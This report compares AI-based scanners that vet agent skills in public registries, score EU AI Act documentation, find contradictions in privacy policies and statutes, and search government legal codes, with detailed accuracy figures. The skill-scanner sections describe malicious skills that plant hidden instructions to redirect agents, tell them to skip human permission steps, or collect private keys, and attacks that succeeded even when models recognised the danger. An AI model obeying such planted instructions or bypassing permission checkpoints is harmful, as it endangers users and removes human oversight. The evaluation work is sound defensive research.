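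In Zhao and colleagues' test, Cisco's scanner caught 115 of the 117 malicious skills, but it also flagged 67 of the 117 benign ones. It raised far fewer false alarms in Yang and colleagues' test, which counted a skill as flagged only if the scanner rated a finding high or critical. The two tests also used different benign skills. Zhao and colleagues included some of the most-installed skills on ClawHub, a large public registry, and popular tools may more often have legitimate reasons to use passwords or the network.

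The false alarm rate also depends on the model. With Qwen3.6, which anyone can download, skill-vetter flagged 6% of benign skills, compared with 31% with GPT-5.4. Its precision with Qwen3.6 was 95.7% and its recall was 93.0%.

The scanner's design also affects how many benign skills are flagged. In Cisco's scanner, the language model can add findings or raise their severity, but it cannot remove those that the rules produced. Adding a model therefore raised the share of benign skills flagged from 12% to between 17% and 18%. SkillSpector's model can also reject findings. Adding Qwen3.6 reduced SkillSpector's share from 17% to 7%, but GPT-5.4 added more false alarms than it removed, raising the share to 22%.

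Some scanners do much worse on malicious skills from real registries than on those researchers built for tests. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared scanners on both kinds, mostly using a small model that can run locally. The scanner SkillWard caught 61% and 82% of the malicious skills in two large benchmarks but only 7% of 157 found in registries. AI-Infra-Guard caught 87% of the 157, with 73% precision.

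Incorrect labels may explain part of SkillWard's drop. Yang and colleagues reviewed the same 157 skills and confirmed only 95 as malicious. But SkillWard caught only about 11 of the 157, so even if all 11 were among the 95, its recall would be only about 12%.

A scanner can also flag a malicious skill for the wrong reason. In *SKILLSECURER*, Mecca, Verna and colleagues (2026) ran Cisco's scanner with Claude Sonnet 5 on 165 skills to which researchers had added a harmful instruction. It flagged all 165 but identified the added instruction in only about 79% of them. The team's own scanner, using the same model, identified the instruction in all 165 and in all 180 skills in a second set. Scanners generally detect fewer malicious skills when the harmful instructions are deliberately hidden.

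### False alarms on benign skills

Yang and colleagues examined 2,790 findings behind the false alarms in their test. The largest group, 36%, concerned access to passwords, keys or local settings. For example, a scanner blocked clawcall, which makes phone calls for its user, because clawcall sent an access key to the service that had issued it. Another 19% concerned operations that an attacker might exploit, such as running commands, but an attacker could control the input in only 1% of these.

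A further 10% came from wording that sounded like an attempt to manipulate the agent. One skill included an instruction not to ask for permission before moving to the third phase of a task. Yang and colleagues counted the warning as a false alarm because the skill was not malicious. Sanko and Tian would probably have counted it as a correct finding, because the instruction removes a point at which a person could intervene.

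Running the skill can resolve some of these doubts. On 60 benign skills, Truong-Le and colleagues found that Cisco's scanner flagged 33 with its default settings and 40 with a small language model added. Their own system also runs each skill in a sandbox and gives a language model the results. It flagged 5 of the 60 and caught 85% of 80 malicious skills, the same share as Cisco's scanner with the small model. The two systems differ in other ways, but with the model held constant, adding sandbox evidence to the text of the skill raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.85.

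Some apparent false alarms are real problems. Mecca and colleagues ran their scanner on 130 skills that were probably benign, and it flagged 45 of them (35%), with 87 findings. For 74 of those findings, at least two of the three human reviewers agreed that the weakness was real, although none of the skills appeared malicious. Mecca and colleagues cite false positive rates on probably benign skills of 42.4% for SkillSpector and 84.0% for Cisco's scanner, but those rates may also include warnings about real weaknesses.

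### Malicious skills and careless ones

A skill can be dangerous even if its author meant no harm. For example, a careless author might tell the agent to follow whatever instructions it finds on a web page.

Carelessness appears to be more common than malice in popular skills. Gandhi and colleagues scanned 1,587 skills from the 75 GitHub projects with the most stars, a rough measure of popularity, and their scanner reported 59 findings. Three outside analysts confirmed 53 of them (89.8%) and found no malicious skills. They rated 41 of the confirmed findings low in severity, 11 medium and one high. How many weaknesses the scanner misses is much less certain. In a manual check of 52 skills, it found eight of nine weaknesses, but all 52 came from projects where it had already found something.

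Carelessly written skills can still cause harm. Mecca and colleagues tested attacks on five popular skills with known weaknesses, running each skill with six models. The attacks succeeded in 13 of the 30 combinations, sometimes even though the model had recognised the danger. After the researchers applied suggested repairs to the skills, three attacks still succeeded. Models respond so differently that scanning a skill's text cannot establish what an agent will do. That requires observing the agent at work, as runtime checks against privacy policies do.

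A registry should remove a malicious skill, but the author of a careless one can usually repair it. A scanner that gives both the same "do not install" verdict doesn't help the registry choose between removal and repair. Yang and colleagues excluded risky but well-meant skills and those with unclear intent from their test, because the scanners do not explicitly separate these groups. Their test cases were therefore clearer than those a registry would face.

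### What flag counts in public registries prove

Yang and colleagues collected scan reports for about 84,500 skills on ClawHub. SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of them. It reported at least one high-risk finding in 50.4%, compared with 28.0% for AI-Infra-Guard. These figures reflect the scanners' thresholds more than the number of malicious skills.

Confirmed cases are much rarer. Zhao and colleagues ran SCS on 66,157 ClawHub skills in April 2026, and it flagged 2,473. After running the flagged skills and reviewing the evidence by hand, they confirmed 627 as malicious, about a quarter of those flagged and 0.9% of the total. Two publishers accounted for 88% of the 627, and by mid-July the registry had removed everything they had published. The true number may have been higher, since nobody reviewed the skills SCS did not flag.

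If 1% of skills are malicious and the rates from Yang and colleagues' test hold, only about 13% of the skills that skill-vetter flags with Qwen3.6 would be malicious. At the rates from Zhao and colleagues' test, the share would be under 2% for Cisco's scanner with GPT-5.4.

Different scanners also flag different things. Gao and colleagues compared four scanners' public reports on 386 skills. They grouped the findings by how the reported threat works and counted each type of threat in each skill once. Only one scanner reported the threat in 79.9% of these cases. For example, one scanner recommended blocking a voice-messaging skill because of how it handled an access token. Another passed the skill but noted missing warnings, and the other two passed it without mentioning the token. *Context Matters* (2026) also found that the share of skills flagged depends heavily on the scanner, and suggests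 that many flagged skills are not malicious.

A single broad rule can account for many of a scanner's flags. Mecca and colleagues examined 954 popular skills on skills.sh, of which three outside scanners had together flagged 378. The scanner from the security company Snyk had flagged 326, including 169 solely because they read content from third parties, which is often a skill's purpose. Without that rule and another about external dependencies, Snyk's total would have been 61.

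Even the strongest warnings need checking. *Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) reports that SkillSpector, running without a language model, rated 8 of 232 benchmark skills "do not install". Two separate readings by Claude and one by GPT-5.5 found a real concern in only one of the eight, the same one each time. That security-testing skill told the agent to collect private keys its task did not need.

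## Document scanners compared with legal and privacy experts

How well document scanners compare with human experts depends mostly on the task. In one test, the best language model scored fictional AI systems for compliance with EU law much as a panel of legally trained people did. In another, about three-quarters or more of the contradictions that models reported in real privacy policies were false alarms. These results are compatible because scoring a short passage is much easier than searching a long document for a rare fault. The experts also disagree among themselves, which limits what close agreement with them can prove.

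### Fictional AI systems and the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, to document how they meet its requirements. Companies publish almost none of this documentation, so Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *AIReg-Bench*, used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to write some. The model generated a fictional system, then a subtle way it might breach one article of the Act, and finally a matching excerpt of technical documentation. The 120 excerpts cover eight uses, including gas supply, exam supervision and credit scoring, and five articles, on risk management, data, record keeping, human oversight, and accuracy and security. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a violation.

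The six annotators were two qualified lawyers, three law graduates and a law student. Three of them read each excerpt and scored the probability that the system complied with the article, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). They were allowed about 20 minutes per excerpt and were asked for a written justification. Ten language models then did the same task with the same materials but, unlike the annotators, could not look things up.

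One excerpt describes SafeRoute, an invented system that predicts road hazards. Its training data come mostly from wealthy city centres. Outlying areas have about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system underrated the risk there by 17% on average. The developer only partly corrected this and added a warning to the operating instructions. Article 10 of the Act requires representative data. The annotators scored the excerpt 2, 3 and 3, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored it 3. All four assessments included the same weakness and differed only in how much weight they gave it. The annotator who chose 2 would have scored it lower, but thought that Article 10 has too few clear-cut requirements to justify a 1.

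GPT-4.1 mini wrote the SafeRoute excerpt to contain a violation, but the excerpt's median score was 3, a "moderate" probability of compliance. The reference label is this median, regardless of the intended violation.

### How weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha work

If an expert gives an excerpt a 5, a model that gives it a 4 is less wrong than one that gives it a 1. Weighted kappa allows for this by giving each disagreement a penalty equal to the square of the distance between the two scores. Being one point off costs 1, two points 4, three points 9 and four points 16. The average penalty is then compared with what random pairing of the same scores would produce:

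```text
kappa = 1 − (average penalty observed / average penalty expected by chance)
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The published figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro imply that it matched the median expert on 72 excerpts, was one point off on 41 and two points off on 7. With a penalty of 1 for each one-point gap and 4 for each two-point gap, its total is 41 + (7 × 4) = 69, or 0.575 per excerpt. Its kappa of 0.863 implies that chance would give about 4.2 per excerpt, so its average penalty was about 14% of the chance level.

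Krippendorff's alpha has the same form, but it works with any number of raters, even if each scores only some of the items. The annotators' alpha was 0.651, meaning they disagreed about 35% as much as expected by chance. Marino and colleagues call this moderate agreement, too low for strong conclusions.

### Ten models against the median expert

| Model | Weighted kappa | Same score as the median expert | Higher | Lower |
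|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60.0% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 57.5% | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 58.3% | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 52.5% | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 46.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 53.3% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 41.7% | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 38.3% | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 40.0% | 39.2% | 20.8% |
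| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44.2% | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.863 measures its agreement with the median of three experts, while the experts' score of 0.651 measures their agreement with one another. The median is steadier than any one expert's ratings, so these two scores alone don't show that the model is more reliable than the experts. By a rough calculation, a fourth annotator as consistent as the other three would agree with their average at about 0.74.

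Gemini still does better than that figure, and it also did well in a fairer test. On 60 excerpts, Marino and colleagues left out each of three annotators in turn and checked whether each model's scores were close enough to the other two annotators' scores to replace the missing ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed for all three annotators, GPT-5 and Grok 4 for two, and the other seven models for none. The best model therefore tended to come closer to the group's typical view than the group's own members did.

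Several of the weaker models were lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini scored 65 of the 120 excerpts (54.2%) above the median expert and only two below. Leniency is more dangerous than harshness in a scanner, because nobody will look for a breach that a lenient score has hidden, whereas a harsh score only takes up some of a reviewer's time. The F1 scores that Marino and colleagues report are of little help here, because they measure how well a model finds compliant excerpts, while the user of a scanner wants to find violations.

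Telling GPT-4o to be "harsh but fair" reduced its average excess over the experts' scores from 0.46 points to 0.13, but also reduced its kappa from 0.775 to 0.722. The harsh prompt lowered scores, but not the right ones. Adjusting GPT-4o's scores afterwards might work better, because its scores with the normal prompt were too high but mostly in the right order, and it ranked the excerpts about as well as GPT-5 did.

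Access to the law mattered more than tone. GPT-4o's kappa dropped to 0.654 without the text of the relevant article. Saul-54B, an open model trained on legal text, reached 0.596, below every general model in the table, so legal specialisation did not make up for a weaker model.

### An excerpt scored 1, 5 and 5

The annotators disagreed most about whether a credit-scoring system complied with Article 9, which requires a risk management process that continues throughout the system's life. One gave the excerpt a 1 and the other two gave it a 5, so the median is 5 and the benchmark counts the system as very probably compliant.

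| A model's score | Annotators who gave that score | Penalty against the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | one | 16 |
| 3 | none | 4 |
| 4 | none | 1 |
| 5 | two | 0 |

A model that agreed with the first annotator would get the largest possible penalty, while a model that answered 4, a rating nobody gave, would get almost none. The largest penalty would noticeably affect a model's total, since Gemini 2.5 Pro received only 69 penalty points across all 120 excerpts. Gemini's ratings were never more than two points from the median, so it must have given this excerpt at least a 3. If one more of the three annotators had given the excerpt a 1, the median would have been 1, and high ratings would have been penalized instead of low ones.

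Some of the disagreement in the dataset comes from annotators' scoring habits. One annotator tended to score about 0.9 points low and another 0.6 points high, and excluding both raises alpha from 0.651 to 0.786. Marino and colleagues reasonably kept both, because dropping people after seeing their answers would make the data look more reliable than it was. But these habits each shift scores by less than a point, so they don't explain the four-point gap on this excerpt. At least one annotator must have read either the document or the law quite differently from the others.

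The experts had little guidance for settling their disagreements. When the benchmark appeared in February 2026, no court had interpreted the EU AI Act, and the technical standards detailing its requirements were unfinished. Practice under the Act will also take time to develop. *EU AI Act Training Data*, a guide for companies from Humans in the Loop, says the Article 10 duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act will not apply until 2 December 2027. Disagreement was greatest, on average, over Article 10 and Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

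### Newer models and public compliance checkers

The ten models date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published results on this benchmark for the models of 2026. Other legal tests suggest that the strongest newer models perform much better than the rest. *GPBam* (2026), a November benchmark, had 32 models write full legal opinions on German public law cases. Claude Opus 5 scored 76.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash 67.1, while the median model scored 30.2. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) describes a November contest in answering questions about the AI Act, in which the best systems scored around 90%. The worst scored about 30 percentage points lower than the best, although its answers sounded just as professional. Only two of the five specialised entrants beat both general-purpose models in both parts of the contest.

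Higher exam scores don't guarantee closer agreement with experts on matters of judgement. In *MA-Bench* (2026), which concerns operational planning rather than law, Claude Opus 5 agreed with the majority of experts at a kappa of 0.339. Pairs of experts agreed with each other at only 0.43 on average, so a model had a much less settled view to match than it would on an exam.

Most of the compliance checkers that companies can find online work differently from document scanners. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them: eight questionnaires, two chatbots and two tools that analyse technical material. The agreement figures above therefore barely apply to them. The researchers ran six invented cases, including a spam filter and a system that reads employees' emotions, through the eight questionnaires and collected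 48 reports. The checkers generally covered which risk category a system belongs to, but they covered data governance, robustness and cybersecurity less consistently, and their recommendations often just repeated the law. Tao and colleagues warn that relying on the checkers may create a false sense of compliance. One of the 12 had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026.

### Contradictions in ten privacy policies

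Aryal and colleagues set a harder task in their July 2026 comparison of older privacy-policy tools with language models. They gave each scanner ten whole policies from popular apps and had it find the contradictions itself. Two researchers judged the results. They agreed on about 90% of them and counted borderline cases as false.

| Scanner | Contradictions reported | Accepted as real | Precision |
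|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyLint | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.2, minimal prompt | 44 | 4 | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, minimal prompt | 35 | 6 | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, detailed prompt | 28 | 7 | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.2, detailed prompt | 19 | 5 | 26.3% |

PoliGraph, the other older tool, only filters PolicyLint's findings. It correctly rejected all five, leaving none. Five findings are too few to establish PolicyLint's precision, since a tool that was right a quarter of the time would still get five wrong in a row fairly often. PolicyLint also missed all 18 distinct contradictions that the models found, which is stronger evidence against it.

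The models' figures are also imprecise. The best precision was 26.3%, or 5 correct findings out of 19, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 49%. Changing the prompt's format or adding a worked example did not raise precision above 26.3%. The models quoted real sentences but misjudged whether they conflicted. More than 92% of the sentences they quoted as evidence closely matched sentences in the policies, and the others that the researchers checked were shortened or merged quotations.

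### Why high agreement and low precision are compatible

Much of the difference comes from the number of chances to be wrong. Each policy has roughly 19,000 possible pairs of sentences, so the ten policies offer about 190,000 chances to report a false contradiction. GPT-5.2 with the detailed prompt wrongly flagged 14 pairs, a false positive rate below 0.01%, but real contradictions are so rare that these errors still outnumbered its 5 correct findings. A model scoring the AI Act excerpts instead receives one short text and one article, and the researchers designed about two-thirds of the texts to contain a violation.

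The scoring also differs. Weighted kappa drops only slightly when a model gives SafeRoute a 4 and the median expert gave it a 3, whereas a reported contradiction is either accepted or rejected, with no partial credit for a near miss.

The privacy study provides the best evidence that the task matters more than the model. Aryal and colleagues used the same two models to check the same ten policies for a short, specified list of disclosures required by Article 13 of the GDPR. The models' F1 scores ranged from 85% to 94%, against 48% for AutoCompliance, an older tool built for this purpose.

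In *LegalWiz*, Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues (2025) planted contradictions in 50 artificial legal documents for a fictional aerospace company. When annotators saw two statements side by side, they agreed about 95% of the time on whether the statements conflicted (kappa was 0.91 for pairs from one document and 0.83 for pairs from different documents). When people read the documents without being shown the pairs, they noticed a contradiction in only 43% of cases. An expert's reading of a whole document is therefore a poor measure of how many contradictions a scanner has missed.

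Mantravadi and colleagues also tested for contradictions between statements in different documents. GPT-4o's precision fell from 74% within a document to 32% across documents. Combining it with a smaller model trained to recognise contradictions raised precision to 90% within a document and 66% across documents. Wrong findings often paired statements about related but separate matters, such as the penalty for breaking a confidentiality agreement and what a supplier may do once the agreement ends.

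Labelling passages is closer to scoring excerpts than to searching for contradictions, and its results fell between these extremes. On ten of the policies used to train Polisis, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the experts' labels with an F1 of 79%. Aryal and colleagues compare this with the original annotators' agreement of 0.76 and liken the model to an extra annotator. The comparison is loose because 0.76 is a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, while F1 does not.

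### A known conflict in the US tax code

Yadamsuren and colleagues tested whether a language model could find a conflict in a statute that the legal scholar Sarah Lawsky had already identified. Under section 121 of the US tax code, people who sell their main home pay no tax on up to $250,000 of the gain, or $500,000 for a married couple. They must normally have owned and lived in the home for two years, but those who sell early for reasons such as a new job get a reduced limit.

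In the test case, a man has owned and lived in his house for several years. His wife moves in when they marry, and exactly a year later they sell because her workplace has changed. The statute applies the reduction to the joint limit or the individual limits, "whichever is applicable", without specifying which applies when only one spouse qualifies in full. The couple can exclude $500,000 on one reading and $375,000 on the other, which is his full $250,000 plus half of hers.

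The researchers gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, three prompts that revealed progressively more:

1. Asked to find any inconsistency in the section, it missed the conflict.
2. Told that two rules sometimes give different outcomes, it named the wrong two rules.
3. Pointed to the words "whichever is applicable", it explained the conflict correctly.

Yadamsuren and colleagues report this as 33% accuracy, but the only success came after the prompt had identified the disputed phrase, and they ran each prompt only once. Adding the statute's translation into Prolog, a logic language, to the prompts did not help GPT-4o find the conflict any sooner. Its one correct answer with the translation was also less complete, omitting a provision on which the conflict depends.

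Running the logic as a program worked better, but the program first needed considerable repair. With GPT-5's help, the team compared its Prolog version with Lawsky's existing formal model and found four errors. The program encoded only one of the two readings. It based the reduction only on how long people had lived in the home, although the statute uses the shortest of three periods. It also reduced the limit for people who qualified in full, and it let one spouse's history count for both. The corrected program gave the same answer every time. The two readings both produced $500,000 for a couple who each met the two-year rule, as they should, but differed for the couple in the test case. The program could also search for new circumstances in which the readings would differ.

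The first of those errors is the most instructive, because a program that contains only one reading of a clause cannot reveal a second. Somebody has to notice the ambiguity before the solver can be used to explore its consequences, and Lawsky had already noticed this one. The experiment therefore supports using logic to work out where a known ambiguity matters, but offers little evidence that the method finds unknown ones. The first test was not run on any newer model, so it is unclear whether one would find the conflict unaided.

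The finding has little practical effect because an Internal Revenue Service regulation already requires couples in this position to add their separate limits together, for a total of $375,000. A scanner that reads only the statute would still report the inconsistency, and someone would then have to find out that the regulation resolves it.

### Gaps in compliance questionnaires

Companies often assess their AI systems by filling in a questionnaire, which a compliance officer checks for missing safeguards. *ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, November 2026) presents a scanner for such answers. It sorts gaps under the AI Act into 20 types, such as having no monitoring after release or keeping logs for less than the required six months. Fixed rules look for telltale phrases and compare numbers, and a language model handles the answers no rule settles. A final step compares all the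 answers and removes a gap if another answer clearly shows the safeguard exists.

The test used 41 annotated questionnaire items from nine AI systems. Two experts had found 37 gaps in these items. The scanner's F1 was 0.831, compared with 0.533 for GPT-4o when given a few examples. The precision and recall figures imply that the scanner found 32 of the 37 gaps and raised 8 false alarms, while GPT-4o found 24 and raised 29.

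GPT-4o correctly identified the general area of every problem, such as accuracy testing, but it often named the wrong fault within that area, and most of its errors were of this kind. This matters to whoever has to fix the problem, because writing down a pass mark for a test is a different job from building a monitoring system. The rules were especially useful for exact comparisons and caught every case of logs kept for too short a time.

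The evidence is still thin. With 37 gaps, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 72% to 94%, and one system supplied 15 of the 41 items. Driouich and colleagues checked their gap types against real questionnaires while developing them. If those questionnaires overlapped with the test items, the rules may fit the test better than they would fit new questionnaires. The researchers also did not formally measure how closely the two experts agreed. The scanner relies on the company's own answers, so it cannot detect a false claim that monitoring exists.

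### Artificial documents and divided experts

The fictional AI Act documents disclose their flaws, which real ones may not do. The instructions to GPT-4.1 mini ruled out violations that consisted of lies or missing details in the documentation, so each planted flaw had to appear in the text. For example, SafeRoute's developer discloses the share of incident reports from poor districts and the resulting error. A real company with the same problem might never measure it, or might leave it out of the documentation. A scanner would then have to detect that information was missing, and agreement with experts on these excerpts is not evidence that it can.

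The annotators found most of the excerpts convincing, with a median plausibility score of 4 out of 5. The excerpts are therefore a reasonable stand-in for the style of real documentation, but not for its length. Compliance specialists interviewed by Marino and colleagues described assessments as a long exchange between lawyers, engineers and regulators, in which an assessor can ask for whatever is missing. Companies may also learn to write documentation that a particular model rates favorably, and fictional documents with nothing at stake do not test for this.

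Within those limits, high agreement shows that the best models can reproduce the first impression a legally trained reader would form of a short, frank passage. One estimate puts the cost of a full assessment at €7,500 per system, so a cheap first reading could help decide where lawyers should spend their time. That impression may still be legally wrong, and where the annotators disagreed, the benchmark cannot show whether it is.

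Researchers could learn more from the same data by reporting results separately for excerpts on which all three annotators agreed, where the model's errors are easier to identify. They could also compare the model's reasons with the annotators' written justifications, since a model can reach the median score for a reason no lawyer would accept. Scanners could also report more than a single score. For the credit-scoring excerpt, a compliance officer would learn more from the case for a 1, the case for a 5 and the passage on which they differ than from a median of 5.

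## Governments that have scanned their own laws

Several American governments have used language models to scan their own laws, mainly for obsolete, duplicate or conflicting rules rather than dangerous ones. These projects are nevertheless the best-documented use of document scanners on real law. The most thoroughly tested tool, from Stanford University, found almost every provision that earlier researchers had listed and many they had missed. San Francisco used it to cut about 140 required reports. Virginia hired a startup for a similar job in 2025 but does not appear to have published any results.

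### How STARA reads a legal code

Stanford's Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) searches a legal code for every provision that fits a description, such as all those that create a crime. *What Is the Law?*, by Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, illustrates the difficulty of this task with a paragraph of federal law that begins "Any efficiencies or cost savings achieved" and later mentions transfers to "the Corporation". The paragraph isn't a full sentence, and it doesn't specify which corporation is meant or who must do what. A general-purpose retrieval system added two neighbouring paragraphs, but they didn't clarify either point.

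STARA treats the code as a tree. It splits the text into the smallest numbered units, records which unit sits under which, and regroups them into passages of about 1,000 words. It then attaches up to four things to each passage:

- the headings above it
- the definitions that apply to its terms
- the opening words of any sentence that the passage continues
- any later proviso that changes its meaning

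The definition for the paragraph above identifies the US International Development Finance Corporation. The opening words come from a parent provision that requires the president to send Congress a reorganisation plan covering the listed points, so the fragment is part of a required report.

Definitions often apply only to part of a code. Section 41.4 of San Francisco's Administrative Code, for example, defines terms "for purposes of this Chapter 41", so STARA attaches those definitions only to provisions in that chapter.

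For each search, a language model expands the user's description into a detailed rubric. An optional keyword filter narrows the legal code to a few thousand passages, and Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download, evaluates each one and records an explanation. The filter saves money, but it also removes relevant provisions that don't contain its keywords.

Surani and colleagues tested how much the added context helps by searching for federal crimes with parts of the system removed. Precision was 58% with the bare text, 76% with better instructions, 96% with the opening words and provisos, and 98% with the full system. Recall stayed above 98% throughout. The context mostly helped the model reject provisions that resemble crimes, such as civil penalties. The full system described the offence and its punishment completely and correctly in only 76% of sampled cases.

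### Tests against three human surveys

Nobody has a complete list of federal crimes. Justice Department lawyers spent two years counting them in the 1980s and could only estimate that there were about 3,000. Surani and colleagues therefore compared STARA's results with the best existing lists, which they knew were incomplete.

| Search | Already listed | Newly found | Precision | Recall on the existing list |
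|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sections of federal law requiring reports to Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
| Federal criminal provisions | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
| San Francisco commissions and similar bodies | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

Each precision figure comes from a random sample of 50 results from one search. The 94% is 47 correct results out of 50, with a 95% confidence interval of about 84% to 98%. The samples also mix new finds with known ones. If the San Francisco sample matched the overall proportions, only 11 or 12 of its 50 results were new, and all three errors could have been among them. In that case, perhaps only about three-quarters of the 33 new bodies are real.

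STARA's true recall may be lower than reported. The list of federal crimes used to measure it came from a search for stock phrases such as "shall be fined or imprisoned", and STARA also uses keyword filters. Surani and colleagues acknowledge that both methods may miss the same provisions.

Still, the alternatives did far worse. Two city employees searched part of San Francisco's code for about two hours. One found 21 of its 35 known bodies and the other found 30. STARA searched the whole code and 15,833 city resolutions in 20 minutes and used 86 cents of computing time. Surani and colleagues also compared STARA with other AI products from early 2025 on federal crimes. They report that it found seven times as many provisions as the best rival, Google's Gemini Deep Research. An AI survey tool from the legal publisher Westlaw found 7% of the known crimes and cited 121 provisions that do not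 exist.

The list of required reports could also be used to check compliance. STARA identified 1,119 reports that a federal transparency law appears to cover, and only 42 of them were on the official website. Agencies may have written some of the others without posting them.

### San Francisco's required reports

San Francisco's municipal code and the resolutions of its Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, run to nearly 16 million words. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025), STARA found 528 requirements in local law for city departments to write reports. Of these requirements, 488 were open to amendment. The others were in the city charter, came from a voter-approved measure, no longer existed, or were already under revision.

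City staff, not STARA, decided which reports to drop. The city attorney's office asked departments which ones were obsolete, repeated another report or no longer served a purpose. It then proposed deleting 140 and changing 34, for example by making them less frequent, and left the other 314 (64%) alone. One deleted requirement was for a report every two years on newspaper racks, all of which the city had removed. In *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025), City Attorney David Chiu says the city would probably never have attempted the project without STARA, given the length of its legal code.

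The city's announcement gives no error rate for the list of 528. Some mistakes were tolerable for this purpose, because staff would notice a false finding when they read the provision, and a missed provision would only leave an unnecessary report in place. Mistakes matter much more when a scanner is looking for missing safeguards, because the provisions it overlooks may be the dangerous ones.

The 362-page ordinance met more resistance than the list. The Board postponed its vote in June 2026 after the clerk, Angela Calvillo, objected. Mission Local (2026) reports that the official summary left out some changes, and that Calvillo and a member of her staff sometimes could not work out what the text altered. Supervisor Myrna Melgar resorted to running the ordinance through Claude. She questioned, among other things, whether the city should stop tracking equal pay for women.

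The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that the Board removed the section on equal pay reports from the draft because another ordinance had abolished those reports since the draft's introduction more than a year earlier. The Board also restored twice-yearly reports on sexual harassment complaints, then passed the ordinance by 7 votes to 4. According to Hanna (2026), in *Legislative Update*, the mayor signed it on 23 July, and it was due to take effect a month later.

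### When the government's own answers are wrong

Each year, lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months compiling the unemployment insurance laws of all fifty states. Stanford researchers turned this compilation into LaborBench, a set of questions such as whether a given state lets people keep their benefits while starting a business. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested STARA and AI survey tools from Westlaw and its competitor LexisNexis on 1,647 of LaborBench's yes-or-no questions.

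| Tool | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after correcting the reference labels | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The commercial tools made opposite kinds of errors. Westlaw AI tended to answer yes whenever it found a related law, and it wrongly listed 20 states as having the power to deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits. Its 300-character limit also forced the researchers to cut most of the context from their questions. Lexis+ AI missed most of the relevant laws, and half of its answers to 24 test questions changed when the researchers asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

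Afane and colleagues read the statutes behind all 181 of STARA's apparent false positives and concluded that in 135 cases STARA was right and the government's lawyers had missed the provision. Another 44 were reasoning errors by STARA, many involving expired rules that remain in the code, and in the other two it had cited the wrong state's law. The lawyers' omissions included rules on when people can avoid repaying benefits they received by mistake. Nine of the omissions were in the 31 questions about Michigan.

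In at least 8% of the reference labels, the lawyers had therefore wrongly recorded that no provision existed. The true share of wrong labels may be higher, because the researchers did not recheck the answers on which STARA and the lawyers agreed, so a provision that both overlooked would still count as a correct "no".

Correcting these errors reduced the share of STARA's positive answers that seemed wrong from 24% to 6%. Correct findings had been counted as mistakes, as also happens when code scanners report real flaws that nobody has recorded. Anyone using expert labels should recheck a sample of the disagreements before concluding that the scanner is wrong. Rechecking some of the agreements too would reveal mistakes that the experts and the scanner share.

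Afane and colleagues fully rechecked only STARA's errors, so the corrected figure does not measure its lead over its competitors. On three questions where they checked all the tools, 7 of STARA's 9 apparent false positives were correct, compared with 3 of 8 for Lexis+ AI and 5 of 47 for Westlaw AI. A full recheck would change some of the commercial tools' apparent errors to correct answers, but it would also count any newly discovered provisions they had missed as errors. Some of the team helped build STARA, so an independent recheck would be more credible.

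STARA's recall was lower here than in the earlier surveys, partly because different states express the same idea in different words. Two questions accounted for 24 of its 69 misses, and the keyword filter sometimes discarded the relevant law before it reached the model. Some other misses occurred because the government's compilation includes state regulations and official interpretations, while STARA searched only statutes.

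### Virginia's pilot

In July 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered an AI review of all the state's regulations and guidance documents. According to *Governor Glenn Youngkin Issues Executive Order 51* (Governor of Virginia, 2025), the tool would flag regulations that contradict the statutes behind them, redundant rules, and wording that could be simpler. Reeve Bull, the official in charge, said in *Regulatory Functions Most Amenable to AI-Driven Process Improvement* (GW Regulatory Studies Center, 2025) that the tool also looks for requirements that the law permits but does not demand, and compares Virginia's rules with those of neighbouring states.

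The startup Vulcan Technologies supplied the tool under a three-month, $150,000 contract that was due to end in August 2025. VPM News' *Youngkin turns to AI firm* describes a process that starts much like STARA's. The tool collects the regulations and the relevant law and divides them into separate provisions. AI agents then look for possible changes and draft new wording. Agencies receive the results and decide what to cut, and the governor's order requires them to respond, according to the magazine Reason.

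Virginia's often-cited 26.8% cut in regulatory requirements came before the AI review. The governor's announcement of the review already included that figure, and Bull said his office had reached it without AI. Youngkin was also forecasting a 33% cut three days before he signed the order, so a later total of about that size would not show how much the tool contributed.

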